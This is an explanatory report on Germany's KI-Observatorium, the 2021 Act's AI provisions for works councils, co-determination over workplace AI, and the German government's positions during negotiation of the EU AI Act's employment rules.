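# Germany's KI-Observatorium and the law on AI at work: works councils, the EU AI Act and employee data

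## What the observatory is and how it takes part in lawmaking

The KI-Observatorium (Observatory for Artificial Intelligence in Work and Society) is a unit of Germany's Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs (BMAS, "the labour ministry"). It studies how companies and public authorities use AI, how this affects the people who work there, and where the state may need to act. The ministry opened it in March 2020. Since then, lawmakers have taken up AI at work three times. In 2021 the Bundestag, the federal parliament, passed the Works Council Modernisation Act (the 2021 Act), which added AI to the law on works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees. In 2024 the European Union passed its AI Act, which sets strict requirements for many systems used to hire and manage workers. That same year, the labour and interior ministries drafted an Employee Data Act.

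The observatory has no lawmaking power. It belongs to a department of the ministry that writes bills, so it is easy to mistake the department's work for the observatory's.

### The observatory and its department

The department is called the Denkfabrik Digitale Arbeitsgesellschaft, roughly "think tank for the digital working society". The ministry's English name for it is the Policy Lab. The ministry created it in 2018, according to *Fachkräfte, Zukunftskompetenzen und Zukunft der Arbeit* (2026), a chapter of the Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation, the federal government's regular report on research. It was an unusual unit for a German ministry. The Civic Innovation Platform's *The Policy Lab of the Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs* presents it as the ministry's central contact on digital change for researchers, practitioners, employers' associations and trade unions. The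 department's own *Soziale Innovationen* describes a double mission as think tank and "FutureLab".

The Denkfabrik, called Policy Lab Digital, Work & Society in English, set up the observatory to carry out part of the federal government's 2018 AI strategy. It invited guests to a day-long opening at Café Moskau in Berlin on 3 March 2020. The digital industry's association, Bitkom (2020), welcomed the observatory the same day, saying the debate about AI badly needed more sobriety.

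The fullest official account of what followed is parliamentary paper 21/1365 from August 2025, Deutscher Bundestag's *Denkfabrik Digitale Arbeitsgemeinschaft* (2025). In it, the labour ministry responds on the federal government's behalf to written questions from the AfD, the largest opposition party. The title repeats the AfD's slight error in the department's name. The government gave the observatory three tasks. It investigates how AI affects productivity, the quality of work, the interaction of people and machines, skill requirements and inequality. It identifies early where policy is needed. It also works with companies to develop practical solutions, including tools for employees and their representatives, guidelines for introducing AI, and software that helps people supervise AI systems.

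When asked which outside experts had worked with the observatory, the government declined to name individuals because looking up five and a half years of names and positions would take too much staff time. Instead, it supplied a list of more than ninety organisations. Universities and research institutes make up much of the list, which also includes companies such as Siemens and Trumpf, several statutory accident insurers, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, the trade union confederation DGB and the metalworkers' union IG Metall. It includes individual employers but no general employers' federation. The list is incomplete, as it omits the KI-Bundesverband, an association of AI companies that helped write one of the observatory's main publications.

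Most of the observatory's output is dialogue, research and practical guidance. The Deutscher Bundestag paper lists 23 "AI labs" for labour and social authorities that the observatory held or took part in between May 2021 and June 2025. In *Network AI in Labour and Social Administration*, iRights.Lab describes how it supported that network for the ministry and wrote guidelines with the authorities. For *KI-Indikatoren für das KI-Observatorium des BMAS*, Maham and Semenova (2022) collected Twitter data to find out who was shaping the German-language debate about AI and which topics were on the rise. The Bundestag paper's list also includes the openings of two "AI studios" in Munich and Stuttgart, where staff and works councils can try out AI applications on models of real workplaces. Together with two vans that drive to company sites, the studios reached more than 2,300 establishments in 2023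 and 2024. Only one event on the list has regulation as its stated subject, a discussion at the government's Digital Summit in November 2020 that focused on platform work.

None of this is legal advice in the strict sense, and the public record contains no formal legal opinion by the observatory on the 2021 Act, the AI Act or the employee data bill. *Künstliche Intelligenz und betriebliche Mitbestimmung* (Köhne, 2023) is a ten-page discussion paper on a related subject, what AI means for employee representatives. Köhne was a research fellow of the Denkfabrik at the time, but a Berlin research institute published the paper, and a fellow's views do not commit the ministry. Companies can also learn about a works council's rights over AI from bodies outside the labour ministry. One is HUMAINE, a centre in Bochum with funding from the research ministry, whose guide to drafting a company agreement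 on AI, *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026), has a chapter on those rights.

### Works councils and their rights

The observatory's one substantial contribution on law concerns works councils. Under the Works Constitution Act (Betriebsverfassungsgesetz), employees may elect a works council in any establishment with at least five permanent employees who have the right to vote. Electing one is optional, and many workplaces, especially small ones, have none. A works council is separate from a trade union. It represents everyone in the establishment except senior executives and may not call a strike, but it has legal rights of varying strength.

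The works council's weakest right is the right to information. An employer who plans new technical systems or working procedures must tell the works council in good time and hand over the documents. Under the right to consultation, the employer must also discuss the effects on employees early enough to consider the works council's suggestions, but the employer still decides. Companies with more than twenty employees entitled to vote need the works council's consent for hiring, transfers and some other decisions about individual employees. The works council may refuse consent only on grounds listed in the Works Constitution Act, and the employer can then ask a labour court to override the refusal.

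Co-determination is the works council's strongest right. It means the employer may not act without the council's agreement or a ruling that replaces it. The right covers a closed list of subjects, such as the timing of shifts and the use of technical devices that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Much AI software counts as such a device because it records who did what and when.

If the two sides cannot agree on such a subject, either can call in the conciliation board (Einigungsstelle). Each side appoints the same number of members, and both must agree on an impartial chair, often a labour judge. If they cannot, a labour court appoints one. The board decides by majority. The chair abstains from the first vote, but if it is tied, the members deliberate again and the chair joins the second vote, so in practice the chair often decides the outcome. The ruling binds the employer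 and works council like an agreement between them, though either can challenge it in the labour court within two weeks for overstepping the board's discretion. The employer pays for the whole procedure. An employer who wants a system running by spring therefore has a reason to settle early, which gives the works council much of its bargaining power.

### The expert dialogue of 2021

One question in the observatory's largest expert dialogue, on working with AI, was how far these rights suit AI. More than 80 people from research, technology development, companies, unions and civil society took part. In the Deutscher Bundestag paper, the government counted seven online sessions between January and December 2021, but *Arbeiten mit Künstlicher Intelligenz*, the final report by Peters, Dicks and colleagues (December 2022), lists six workshops between September 2020 and December 2021. An extra opening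 or closing session might explain the difference.

The labour ministry commissioned the report and the Denkfabrik published it, but the authors took responsibility for the conclusions, so its recommendations are not ministry policy. Four of the six workshops covered topics far from labour law, such as the image of robots in film and the teaching of AI skills. Most of the passages on law come from the workshop on designing technology in the workplace. Oliver Suchy of the DGB and Lajla Fetic of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation, wrote up that workshop.

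Peters and colleagues argue that AI systems need different levels of scrutiny. Software that saves material can meet a lower standard than software that influences people's careers. They would check whether a system processes employee data and how much room it leaves for human decisions. For AI that affects work processes and employment, they call for providers to have special duties of transparency and documentation, and for independent bodies to be able to inspect the systems.

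The authors argue for stronger participation because employers hold more power than employees. Employers decide on the investment and its aims, know more about what the system does, have more means to judge its risks, and can better foresee job losses or the devaluation of skills. The authors concede that an open company culture can make up for much of this, but in their experience such a culture is far from the rule. They therefore recommend binding arrangements that bring employees in early, such as works agreements (written contracts between employer and works council). They are lukewarm about the 2021 Act, where they write that the importance of co-determination had become visible "in Ansätzen" (in its beginnings).

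The report makes two proposals to politicians on labour law. The first is to examine whether a change in the law could strengthen "procedural" co-determination. The report doesn't define the term, but the context suggests a say throughout the life of a system, from the assessment before purchase to later changes, rather than a single approval at the start. This would suit software that keeps learning after its introduction. The second is to consider binding rights of participation in workplaces that have no works council. That would be a bigger break with German law, which ties nearly all collective rights in the workplace to an elected body. Neither proposal includes a draft clause, a list of the systems it would cover or an estimate of the cost to employers.

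In the report's chapter on participation, Andrea Altepost of RWTH Aachen University and Constanze Kurz of the general works council at Bosch write that many works councils still treat AI as purely technical and leave it to their IT specialists, although it affects pay, job security and training. More rights would not solve that problem, so Peters and colleagues ask for time, training and access to outside expertise for works councils, and for networks of employees who try out new systems. Altepost and Kurz warn that such networks should supplement the legal structures, because solutions from a rival body may lack legitimacy and fail.

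Officials of the DGB and IG Metall and a works council member helped write the report, but nobody from a general employers' federation did. An employers' lawyer would probably have asked whether slower introduction of AI is acceptable, and the report gives that objection little space. The report appeared a year and a half after the 2021 Act became law, so it can only have influenced later legislation, although the discussions behind it overlapped with the making of that Act.

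### From ministry draft to law

Officials in the responsible ministry write the first draft for a German government bill, the Referentenentwurf. They clear it with the other ministries and consult the federal states and the associations concerned. At this stage any minister in the coalition can hold it up. If the cabinet adopts the draft, it becomes a government bill and goes to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, for comment. The Bundestag then debates it in three readings, and committees work through the details after the first. The Bundesrat votes again, the federal president signs, and the law appears in the official gazette. A bill lapses if the Bundestag has not passed it by the end of its term. For EU regulations such as the AI Act, the German government negotiates the text with the other member states, and the finished regulation applies directly.

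The Denkfabrik works at the first stage of this process. The government wrote in the Deutscher Bundestag paper that the department took part in a large number of legislative projects in the 2021 to 2025 parliamentary term, and gave eighteen examples. The government described the department's role differently from project to project. The Denkfabrik "took part" in the negotiations on the AI Act and in drafting the German law to implement it. It led the work on the German position on the EU directive on platform work. For the Employee Data Act, it drew up a ministry draft after coordinating the work of an independent advisory council on the subject.

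The observatory does not appear in any of the eighteen examples. The government discussed it in separate answers about experts and events. The draft federal budget for 2025, which the AfD quoted in its questions, has the same division of labour, with the observatory concentrating on the use of AI in companies and administration and the Denkfabrik developing statutory rules on platform work and employee data.

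In practice the line is probably less clear. Markus Dicks, the second author of the dialogue report, was also one of its editors at the Denkfabrik, and colleagues in one department presumably read each other's work. But no public document links a clause in any of the three laws to a finding of the observatory. The government's list can't settle this for the 2021 Act, because the Bundestag passed that law in the previous term. It remains unclear who in the ministry prepared the Act's AI provisions.

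### After the change of government

The coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats that took office in May 2025 kept the observatory. Two months later the OECD's *Observatory for AI in Work and Society* (2025), an entry in its database of national AI policies, listed it as active and non-binding, with guidelines and policy recommendations as its products. In the latest evidence, the federal research report of 2026, the government describes the observatory in the present tense as a body that works with partners from business, research, unions and civil society to develop practical solutions for the use of AI in companies (Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation). In 2025 the government had named the early detection of policy needs as a task of the observatory, but the 2026 report lists it as a task of the Denkfabrik. This may reflect a shift towards practical help, or only the brevity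 of the report's one-sentence description of the observatory.

The observatory's research is still difficult. *Folgen von KI für den Arbeitsmarkt*, a Bundestag notice of August 2026, reports that the effects of AI on the labour market are hard to separate from those of a weak economy and an ageing population.

Bärbel Bas, the Social Democrat who was then labour minister, told the re:publica conference in 2026 that AI needed regulation and should not be left to "tech bros". She also expected "various debates" with the coalition partner on the subject, the trade magazine handwerk.com reported in *KI führt eher zum Jobumbau als zum Jobabbau*. By November, Alexander Schweitzer was labour minister, according to the labour ministry (BMAS) press release on that month's unemployment figures, *Wer jungen Menschen Chancen gibt, investiert in unser aller Zukunft* (2026).

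## The 2021 Act: works councils and AI

The 2021 Act was mainly meant to preserve works councils. In 2019 only 9 percent of eligible establishments in western Germany and 10 percent in eastern Germany had one. The Act made councils easier to found, let them meet by video and gave them a say in how people work remotely. It also added three short provisions on AI. These gave works councils easier access to experts and confirmed that two existing rights apply to AI, but did not give them a veto over the technology.

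### From the ministry draft to the Act

The labour ministry's first version, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Förderung der Betriebsratswahlen und zur Stärkung der Betriebsräte*, dates from 21 December 2020. Its short title was Betriebsrätestärkungsgesetz, or Works Council Strengthening Act. On 31 March 2021 Chancellor Angela Merkel sent the Bundesrat the Bundesregierung's (federal cabinet's) version, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Förderung der Betriebsratswahlen und der Betriebsratsarbeit* (2021). In the short title, "modernisation" had replaced "strengthening". She marked the bill as urgent so that parliament could finish before the summer break.

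The cabinet had also narrowed the rule on experts. The ministry draft would have let a works council bring in an IT expert, without having to show a need, in every matter under § 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act. That provision gives works councils co-determination over technical monitoring devices, which include a great deal of ordinary office software. The cabinet's version covered only AI. The government gave no reason for the change in the bill, and it kept its estimate of what the whole package would cost business at 4,044,500 euros a year despite the narrower rule.

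As a side effect, the change made the rule's scope less clear. Courts have interpreted § 87(1) no. 6 for decades, so lawyers can usually tell which software it covers. The term "artificial intelligence" was new to the Works Constitution Act, which does not define it. In one respect, the cabinet's rule was wider than the ministry's, because it also applies to AI that does not monitor anyone.

The government took its main reason from its 2018 AI strategy. It argued that involving works councils early builds trust among employees, which companies need to introduce AI successfully. It also argued that councils clearly needed help with such a complex technology, and that disputes over whether an expert was necessary should stop. It singled out hiring, where companies already used algorithmic systems and works councils had to monitor the equal treatment of women and men.

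The Bundestag's labour committee held a hearing on 17 May 2021 that also covered motions from the FDP, the Left and the Greens. Parliament passed the three AI provisions unchanged. The Act took effect on 18 June 2021, according to the DGB union confederation's brochure on the new rules, *Betriebsrätemodernisierungsgesetz*.

### The three AI provisions

Before 2021, a works council could already bring in outside experts, but only by agreement with the employer and only as far as its tasks required it. An employer could therefore object that the council did not need one. Under the new sentence in § 80(3), an expert counts as necessary if the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI to carry out its tasks, so the employer can no longer raise that objection in such cases.

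The employer and the works council must still agree on the subject, the expert, the fee and the timing. If the employer refuses, the council has to ask a labour court to replace the missing agreement, which takes time. As the Bundesregierung explained in the bill, the presumption applies only to the AI part of a project, and a council that wants a second expert on the same subject has to show the need, as before. The two sides may also agree on a standing expert whom the council can call at any time.

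§ 90(1) no. 3 gives the works council a right to information and consultation on planned working procedures. The 2021 Act added the words "including the use of artificial intelligence". The government called this a clarification, and the DGB agreed that the right had already covered AI.

§ 95 covers selection guidelines, the general criteria by which a company chooses people for hiring, transfer, regrading or dismissal. These guidelines are subject to co-determination, and in establishments with more than 500 employees the council can also demand that the employer draw them up. The new § 95(2a) applies these rules to guidelines that AI helps to draw up, including those an AI application produces on its own.

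None of the three provisions is a co-determination right over AI as such. Lawmakers could have created one, since the same Act added a co-determination right over remote work. That right covers how remote work is organised, but not whether the company offers it.

The missing definition matters most for § 80(3), where an employer can argue that a program is not AI. The government noted only that AI can be pure software or part of a machine. Since 2024 companies have been able to borrow the definition in the EU AI Act. *Muster Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2026), a model works agreement from the Bavarian employers' association vbw, copies it word for word. The borrowed definition helps only companies that sign such an agreement. In November 2025 Südwesttextil, a regional textile employers' association, noted in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025) that Germany still had no legal definition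 of its own.

Federal authorities have staff councils instead of works councils, under a separate law that has no provisions on AI. Zöllner (2024) reports in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb* that some observers have called for lawmakers to add such provisions.

### The older right over monitoring technology

A works council that wants to influence an AI system will usually start with § 87(1) no. 6, which does not mention AI. The provision covers devices "intended" to monitor employees, but the courts read "intended" broadly and include any device that can monitor them, even if the employer does not plan to use it that way.

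The law firm CMS, in *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, expects the right to apply regularly when a company introduces an AI system or adds AI components to existing software. Its example is Microsoft's Copilot, which can write minutes of Teams meetings. Buschmann and Klee (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz als Herausforderung für das Arbeitsrecht*, report that a speaker at a legal conference took a similar view. The speaker thought no. 6 was the most promising right and had doubts about no. 7, which covers health protection.

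The Hamburg labour court found a limit to this right on 16 January 2024. A global manufacturer of medical technology had allowed its employees to use ChatGPT and similar tools for work. Use was voluntary, and employees had to use and pay for their own private accounts (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024). The company put guidelines on its intranet. Its works council asked for a temporary injunction ordering the company to ban the tools and take down the guidelines.

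The court refused, finding no right of co-determination under § 87(1) no. 1 (rules of conduct), no. 6 or no. 7. According to Bird & Bird's *Erstes Urteil zu Rechten des Betriebsrats bei Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz*, the court saw no monitoring by the employer because employees used ChatGPT voluntarily and through the browser. OpenAI might record what they typed, but the employer could not see those records.

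This was an interim decision by a court of first instance, and it depends heavily on the staff's use of private accounts. Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) sums up the rule as applying to employers who provide no AI infrastructure of their own. A company that buys licences and manages the accounts can often see usage data, which makes no. 6 relevant again. The decision also gives employers an incentive to avoid co-determination by sending staff to private accounts, even though this gives the employer less control over confidential data. No higher court appears to have ruled yet on this point or on the three AI provisions of 2021.

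### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company with 600 employees, all in one establishment with a works council, buys software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates.

The council's rights begin at the planning stage. The company has to explain the system, hand over the documents and discuss what will change for the people in its HR department (§ 90). The council can make suggestions but cannot stop the purchase. Because it has to assess an AI system, it can also ask for an expert, and the company can dispute only the terms (§ 80(3)).

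If HR managers decide that experience counts for half the score and a degree for a third, they have drawn up selection guidelines, which need the works council's consent under the old § 95. The new paragraph matters when the software works out its own criteria, for instance from the company's past hires. The company then can't avoid the consent requirement by arguing that no manager wrote guidelines. A score that recruiters are free to ignore is a harder case. The company could call it a mere suggestion, and the council could answer that a recruiter with 400 applications will rarely look past the top of the list.

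Because the establishment has more than 500 employees, the council can also demand a guideline itself. It could ask, for example, that career breaks for childcare not count against a candidate, and go to the conciliation board if the company refuses. If applicants have to fill in an online questionnaire, the questions need the council's consent too (§ 94).

Before the company switches the software on, it also has to comply with § 87(1) no. 6. This right protects employees, not outside applicants, but it applies here because the software probably records which recruiter opened which application and how long the decision took, and it may rank employees who apply for another post. The company must wait until the council agrees or the conciliation board has ruled. If it goes ahead anyway, the council can ask a labour court to stop it.

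So the council can block the launch, but on grounds that have little to do with fairness to applicants. Under no. 6, the board can decide who may see the logs and when the company must delete them. It can't change the ranking, which falls under § 95. The council can still use its say over the logs to bargain over the ranking, which is probably where it has most of its practical influence.

Each hire then needs the council's consent under § 99. The company has to show the council the documents of all applicants, including those ranked lowest. The Federal Labour Court ruled in December 2023 that in a digital procedure, it is enough if council members can open the files in the recruitment software on company laptops (newsletter of the law firm michels.pmks, 2024).

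The council has a week to refuse. One permitted ground is that the hire breaks agreed selection guidelines. The council's position is weaker if the company never asked it to approve the guidelines. In *Versetzung* (24 September 2024), the Bundesarbeitsgericht held that using unapproved guidelines does not make a transfer unlawful in a way that lets the council refuse consent. The same reasoning would probably apply to hires. A council that discovers an unapproved ranking would do better to ask a court to stop the ranking than to fight each appointment.

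Alongside these rights, the EU AI Act imposes its own duty to inform workers. Buschmann and Klee also report the view that producing a ranking may by itself fall under the EU's data protection rule against purely automated decisions.

### The employers' case and the unions' case

In its statement for the hearing, *Belastungsmoratorium umsetzen* (2021), the Confederation of German Employers' Associations (BDA) opposed all three provisions. It objected mainly to the presumption in § 80(3). It argued that the old necessity test had kept costs down and that, without it, employers would pay for outside advice on simple IT questions. It wanted the law to give priority to in-house experts, because they know the company best. It could cite two Federal Labour Court decisions, from 1992 and 2005, under which a council must first exhaust the information available inside the company.

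The government had estimated that 1,371 works councils a year would each use the new rule for one day, at 833 euros a day. It took the daily rate from an internet search and the number of councils from a survey on new technology in general, not on AI. The BDA replied that some experts charged councils up to 1,700 euros. Even at that rate, the national total would be only about 2.3 million euros. The one-day assumption is more questionable, since a system that keeps changing may need several visits. The presumption doesn't let councils spend freely, however, because the employer still has to agree to the fee, or a court has to replace the employer's agreement.

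The employers' second complaint was delay. They argued that the broad reading of § 87(1) no. 6 might have suited a video system of the 1980s, but not software that is constantly updated. In their view, a company should not have to negotiate for months over an update, and perhaps go to the conciliation board. The BDA asked lawmakers to exempt simple updates and set deadlines for agreement. It cited a rule in force from 1996 to 1998 that had capped some negotiations at three months, including time before the conciliation board. This is the employers' best argument, though it concerns the old law more than the new one. Its weakness is that an update can change how an AI system affects people's work, and the label "update" doesn't show whether it will.

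They also thought the changes to §§ 90 and 95 unnecessary, because both sections already covered AI. They feared that courts would read new rights into the changes, even a say over the algorithm itself. Vendors treat the algorithm as a trade secret, so an employer may not have it to disclose. A works council could answer that the employer chose the vendor and can make access to information a condition of the contract.

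The DGB also saw little new in § 90 but drew the opposite conclusion. It welcomed the easier access to experts but called the Act at most a small step in the right direction. An expert can tell a council what is wrong with a system, but the council may have no right that lets it act on the advice. The DGB therefore demanded a compulsory "procedural" right of co-determination over the introduction of AI. Peters and colleagues later took up much the same idea in the observatory's dialogue report.

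The unions are concerned about a gap that would appear if an AI system took over the interesting half of employees' work but recorded nothing about them. § 87(1) no. 6 would not apply, and under § 90 the works council could only discuss the system with the employer. Employers would reply that what work a company does, and with which tools, is a business decision. The disagreement is more about power in the company than about AI, so a better definition of AI would not settle it.

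### What works councils told the HIIG researchers

Köhne and two co-authors wrote their discussion paper on how such negotiations go in practice within a project on AI and knowledge work at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. The Denkfabrik funded the project from May 2019 to September 2022 as part of the observatory's work.

The researchers first carried out case studies in companies that use AI and interviewed works council members, union officials and former council members who now work as consultants. On 25 January 2022, seven months after the Act took effect, they held a three-hour online workshop with 26 works council members and union officials. IG Metall's network on AI and process automation co-organised it, and most participants belonged to that network. Participants and researchers wrote their points on a shared whiteboard, and the researchers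 then evaluated what was collected. Managers attended two separate workshops.

The participants found AI hard to define and often did not know whether a product contained it. They disagreed on whether negotiations needed a fixed definition. Employers gave them too little information, so some used data protection and workplace safety law to obtain it. Project leaders were often based abroad, such as in the United States, and had little understanding of German co-determination. Participants also had trouble finding suitable trainers and experts, and the right to an expert under § 80(3) is less useful if good ones are scarce.

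They preferred to agree on a system's purposes and on regular reviews rather than on detailed technical rules. They liked pilot projects but worried that a pilot could bypass the normal process for introducing AI. Some discussed a central committee that could veto any AI project. They also considered legally requiring employers to report each new AI system, with a data sheet on its aims and the people responsible.

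Köhne and colleagues concluded that the participants were open to AI and did not want to prevent it. But the participants were a small group of interested people, mostly from one union's AI network, and they knew that researchers were listening. The paper is useful as a list of practical problems, but it can't show how common they are, and it did not test whether the 2021 Act had changed anything.

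### Proposals for a further reform

The DGB published a complete draft of a new Works Constitution Act in April 2022. On 11 July 2025 the Bundesrat (2025), which represents the states, passed a resolution that cited the draft with approval. It credited the 2021 Act with first steps but called for a fundamental revision, arguing that individual corrections were no longer enough.

On AI, the Bundesrat asked the federal government to give works councils' rights over employee data a reliable legal basis. It added in its reasons that councils should have co-determination and a right of initiative when employers set performance targets or systematically review the demands of a job. These rights would cover some uses of AI that § 87(1) no. 6 may not, but the resolution contains no draft clause and does not bind the government. The Bundesrat also wanted to extend the Works Constitution Act to some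 self-employed people who depend on one client, and to give unions digital access to workplaces.

The Bundesrat also had newer figures, which showed that 6 to 7 percent of eligible establishments had a works council in 2023, down from 12 percent in 2000. Stronger rights for works councils over AI would not help employees in establishments without a works council.

The 2025 coalition agreement promises to develop co-determination further, including on AI. In February 2026 the unions were still asking for "new, clear rules" on AI in the DGB's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026). Employers' associations see less need for new rules. Südwesttextil argued in its November 2025 paper that many rules already governed AI at work. Meanwhile, companies turn to private guidance. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026) is a guide to drafting works agreements on AI, and Covington's *German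 co-determination framework for employers (As of July 2026)* (2026) advises companies to check early which of the works council's rights apply.

In the 2021 bill, the government promised to evaluate the changes in June 2026, five years after they took effect. The labour ministry was to examine, among other things, whether the Act had helped works councils deal with IT in the workplace. For this, the ministry planned to survey works councils and ask the unions for statements, but the government did not mention asking employers.

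## The labour ministry and workplace AI in the EU AI Act

In April 2021, while the Bundestag was still working on the 2021 Act, the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act. Unlike the German law, it is product law, similar to the rules for lifts or toys. It sets conditions that an AI system must meet before companies may sell or use it. The conditions depend on the system's purpose. The EU bans a few purposes outright, attaches strict duties to those it considers high-risk, requires disclosure for some others, such as chatbots, and leaves the rest unregulated.

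The Commission put employment on the high-risk list (Annex III, point 4). According to the DGB's summary, the entry covered software that places job advertisements, filters applications, assesses candidates in interviews or tests, helps decide on promotion and dismissal, assigns tasks, or monitors performance and behaviour. German unions and employers argued for almost three years about how much of this should stay high-risk. The federal government cared more about whether Germany could keep stricter rules of its own.

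### What the high-risk label requires

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. It has to manage risks throughout the system's life, make sure the system keeps logs, design it so that people can supervise it, write instructions for use and register it in an EU database. Providers of employment software check their own compliance and don't need an outside body to approve the product.

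The deployer, here the employer, has fewer duties than the provider. According to a guide for companies, the BDA's *EU AI Act* (2026), employers must follow the instructions for use and assign supervision to people with the necessary training and authority. They must use input data that suit the purpose and are representative enough, and keep the logs for at least six months. They must also tell the affected employees and the works council before they start using the system. If they have reason to think it poses a disproportionate risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider.

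An employer can also become a provider, for example by putting its own name on a high-risk system, changing it substantially, or giving an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. This could apply to companies that use general chatbots. The BDA's example is an HR department that uses Google's Gemini to compare and pre-sort CVs. That use is high-risk, although Gemini itself is not. The guide treats employers who use a chatbot in a high-risk area, but within its intended purpose, as only deployers. But sorting applicants looks a lot like a new purpose. If a supervisory authority took that view, the HR department would have to manage risks and prepare technical documentation for a system it did not build and cannot inspect.

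### The German position

The federal government told the Bundestag that it broadly shared the Commission's aims and wanted a balance between regulation and room for innovation. Its main request for the workplace was an opening clause, which lets member states keep or pass their own rules.

Germany had a legal reason to want the AI Act to explicitly allow national rules on AI at work. The first recital of the draft, printed with Germany's comments in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), ruled out national restrictions on the use of AI unless the regulation explicitly allowed them. A law that requires a works council's consent before AI can be used could look like such a restriction. The draft left existing EU employment law untouched, but works councils get their rights from German law. In these comments of September 2022, which it called preliminary, Germany asked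 the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, to also mention national rules that supplement EU data protection law.

The DGB had raised the problem in response to the 2021 proposal. It argued that the AI Act could not regulate employment relationships because the Commission had based it on the EU's power over the internal market, which does not extend to labour law. It still wanted the text to say explicitly that national laws and collective agreements could go further.

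The government took up this demand in a written opinion of 8 November 2022. It wrote that "specific national regulations" had to be possible in order to "ensure the fundamental rights, health, and safety of workers", according to the translation in the DGB's *Is the EU AI Regulation being rendered ineffective?* (2023). The civil rights group Digitalcourage later published the opinion, but the press reported on a different passage. Basic Thinking's *Biometrische Überwachung* (2023) reported that Germany did not want EU law to rule out identifying people from biometric data after the event, such as when the police evaluate evidence.

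Ten days after the opinion, the member states' ambassadors agreed on a common text, which had no opening clause for labour law. Germany voted in favour but still hoped for changes, according to Table.Briefings' *AI Act still about details* (2022). When the ministers adopted the text on 6 December, Germany again agreed and attached a three-sentence declaration (Council of the EU, *Statement by Germany*, 2022). In it, Germany supports the text, sees "some need for improvements on certain aspects" and refers to the comments of 8 November, but does not mention workers. The declaration allowed Germany to raise the demand for an opening clause again in the talks with the European Parliament, but Germany had already voted for the text without obtaining one.

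In August 2023, while those talks were under way, the Bundesregierung (2023) answered questions from the Left party in parliamentary paper 20/8179. The government had not yet decided whether to support the "filter", an exemption for less risky systems on the high-risk list. It was also undecided on whether the EU should classify emotion recognition as high-risk, as the Council wanted, or ban it. The Left had asked for scientific evidence that such software works, and the government gave none. Germany still had no position on two of the main workplace questions four months before the negotiators reached a deal in December.

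The labour ministry saw no reason to depart from the EU's usual system of product supervision, under which authorities mostly check products after they reach the market. It supported exempting high-risk systems already in use, unless someone changes them substantially. It also said it was pushing for rights for affected people, which product law normally does not include.

The Left also asked whether people have a right to human review when software makes only part of a decision. The government saw no gap in the law because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already lets people object to decisions based solely on automated processing, and a human makes the decision when software only prepares it. This gives little protection to an applicant whose recruiter simply follows the score. The European Court of Justice took a stricter view in a December 2023 case about the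 German credit agency Schufa, ruling that a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily.

These are all joint positions of the federal government. The Denkfabrik took part in the negotiations, but the economy ministry sent the 2023 answers. Hubertus Heil, then labour minister, had an obvious interest in a clause that protects German labour law, but that does not prove that he or his officials put it into the German position.

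### The dispute over the filter

The Council's December 2022 text exempted systems on the high-risk list if their output was "purely accessory" to the decision and therefore unlikely to cause a significant risk. Its example was software that translates documents for information or filing. The Commission was to settle the details within a year of the Act's entry into force.

The exemption is harmless for translation, but in hiring it could have covered most software, because nearly every vendor of recruitment software can say that a human makes the final choice. In its January 2023 paper, the DGB called the exemption a giant loophole and argued that nobody could define in advance which results are immaterial. A provider does not know how each customer will use its product. One company may glance at a score while another, using the same software, invites only the top ten applicants. The DGB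 also doubted that there would be enough democratic control if the Commission settled the question later on its own.

The DGB also objected that the Council's text would let the Commission remove whole areas from the high-risk list and weigh a system's likely benefits against its risks. It found it hard to see how a benefit to society could offset the loss of an individual's fundamental rights. The Council had also narrowed the entry on assigning tasks to systems that assign them based on people's behaviour or personal characteristics. The DGB feared that much of the software that organises work would no longer count as high-risk. It also wanted independent bodies, rather than providers, to check high-risk systems.

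The employers set out their case in July 2023 in *Kernforderungen zur EU-Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz*, a joint paper by BDA and the industry federation BDI. The Parliament had by then adopted its own filter, and the employers urged negotiators to keep it. They argued that the context and type of use should decide whether a system is high-risk, because a blanket classification would burden harmless applications too. They said uncertainty about the classification would hit small companies and start-ups hardest. They rejected compulsory outside checks for most systems as costly, slow and of little benefit. For the workplace, they considered the existing rights of works councils sufficient and opposed any requirement to obtain each employee's consent.

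Employers are right that a harmless program, such as one that finds duplicate applications, does not need the same risk management as one that rejects people. But if the risk depends on context, as they argue, the vendor is badly placed to judge it, because the customer creates the context.

The unions moved some way towards this view. In June 2023, the DGB still demanded that AI be classified by area of use alone (*KI Verordnung der EU Kurzbewertung der Position des Europaeischen Parlaments*, 2023). Failing that, it wanted a risk assessment of every AI application at work before it was classified. In October, the DGB (2023) proposed a model with three levels: minimum standards for all AI, further duties in sensitive areas such as employment, and the strictest duties for particular high-risk applications within those areas. Unions and employers would help define these applications, and every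 employer that used one would have to involve employees and their representatives in assessing its effects on the workplace. Both sides now accepted that some HR software is riskier than the rest, but they disagreed about who should decide which software that is.

### What the final Act says

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Act's high-risk list if it poses no significant risk and does one of four types of task: performing a narrow procedural task, improving the result of work a human has already done, detecting patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or doing preparatory work for an assessment. There is no general exemption for "accessory" output, and a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. The provider decides whether an exemption applies, but must document its reasons and show them to the authorities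 on request.

In *KI-Verordnung der EU* (2024), the DGB welcomed the criteria as clearer than the Council's version but wanted to examine whether they would work. It had less success on other points. The Council's narrower wording on task assignment survived, so a warehouse system that gives the next order to the closest worker is probably not high-risk under this entry, while one that favours the fastest pickers is. Providers of employment software still check their own compliance. Mainly public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess the effects on fundamental rights, so most employers do not have to.

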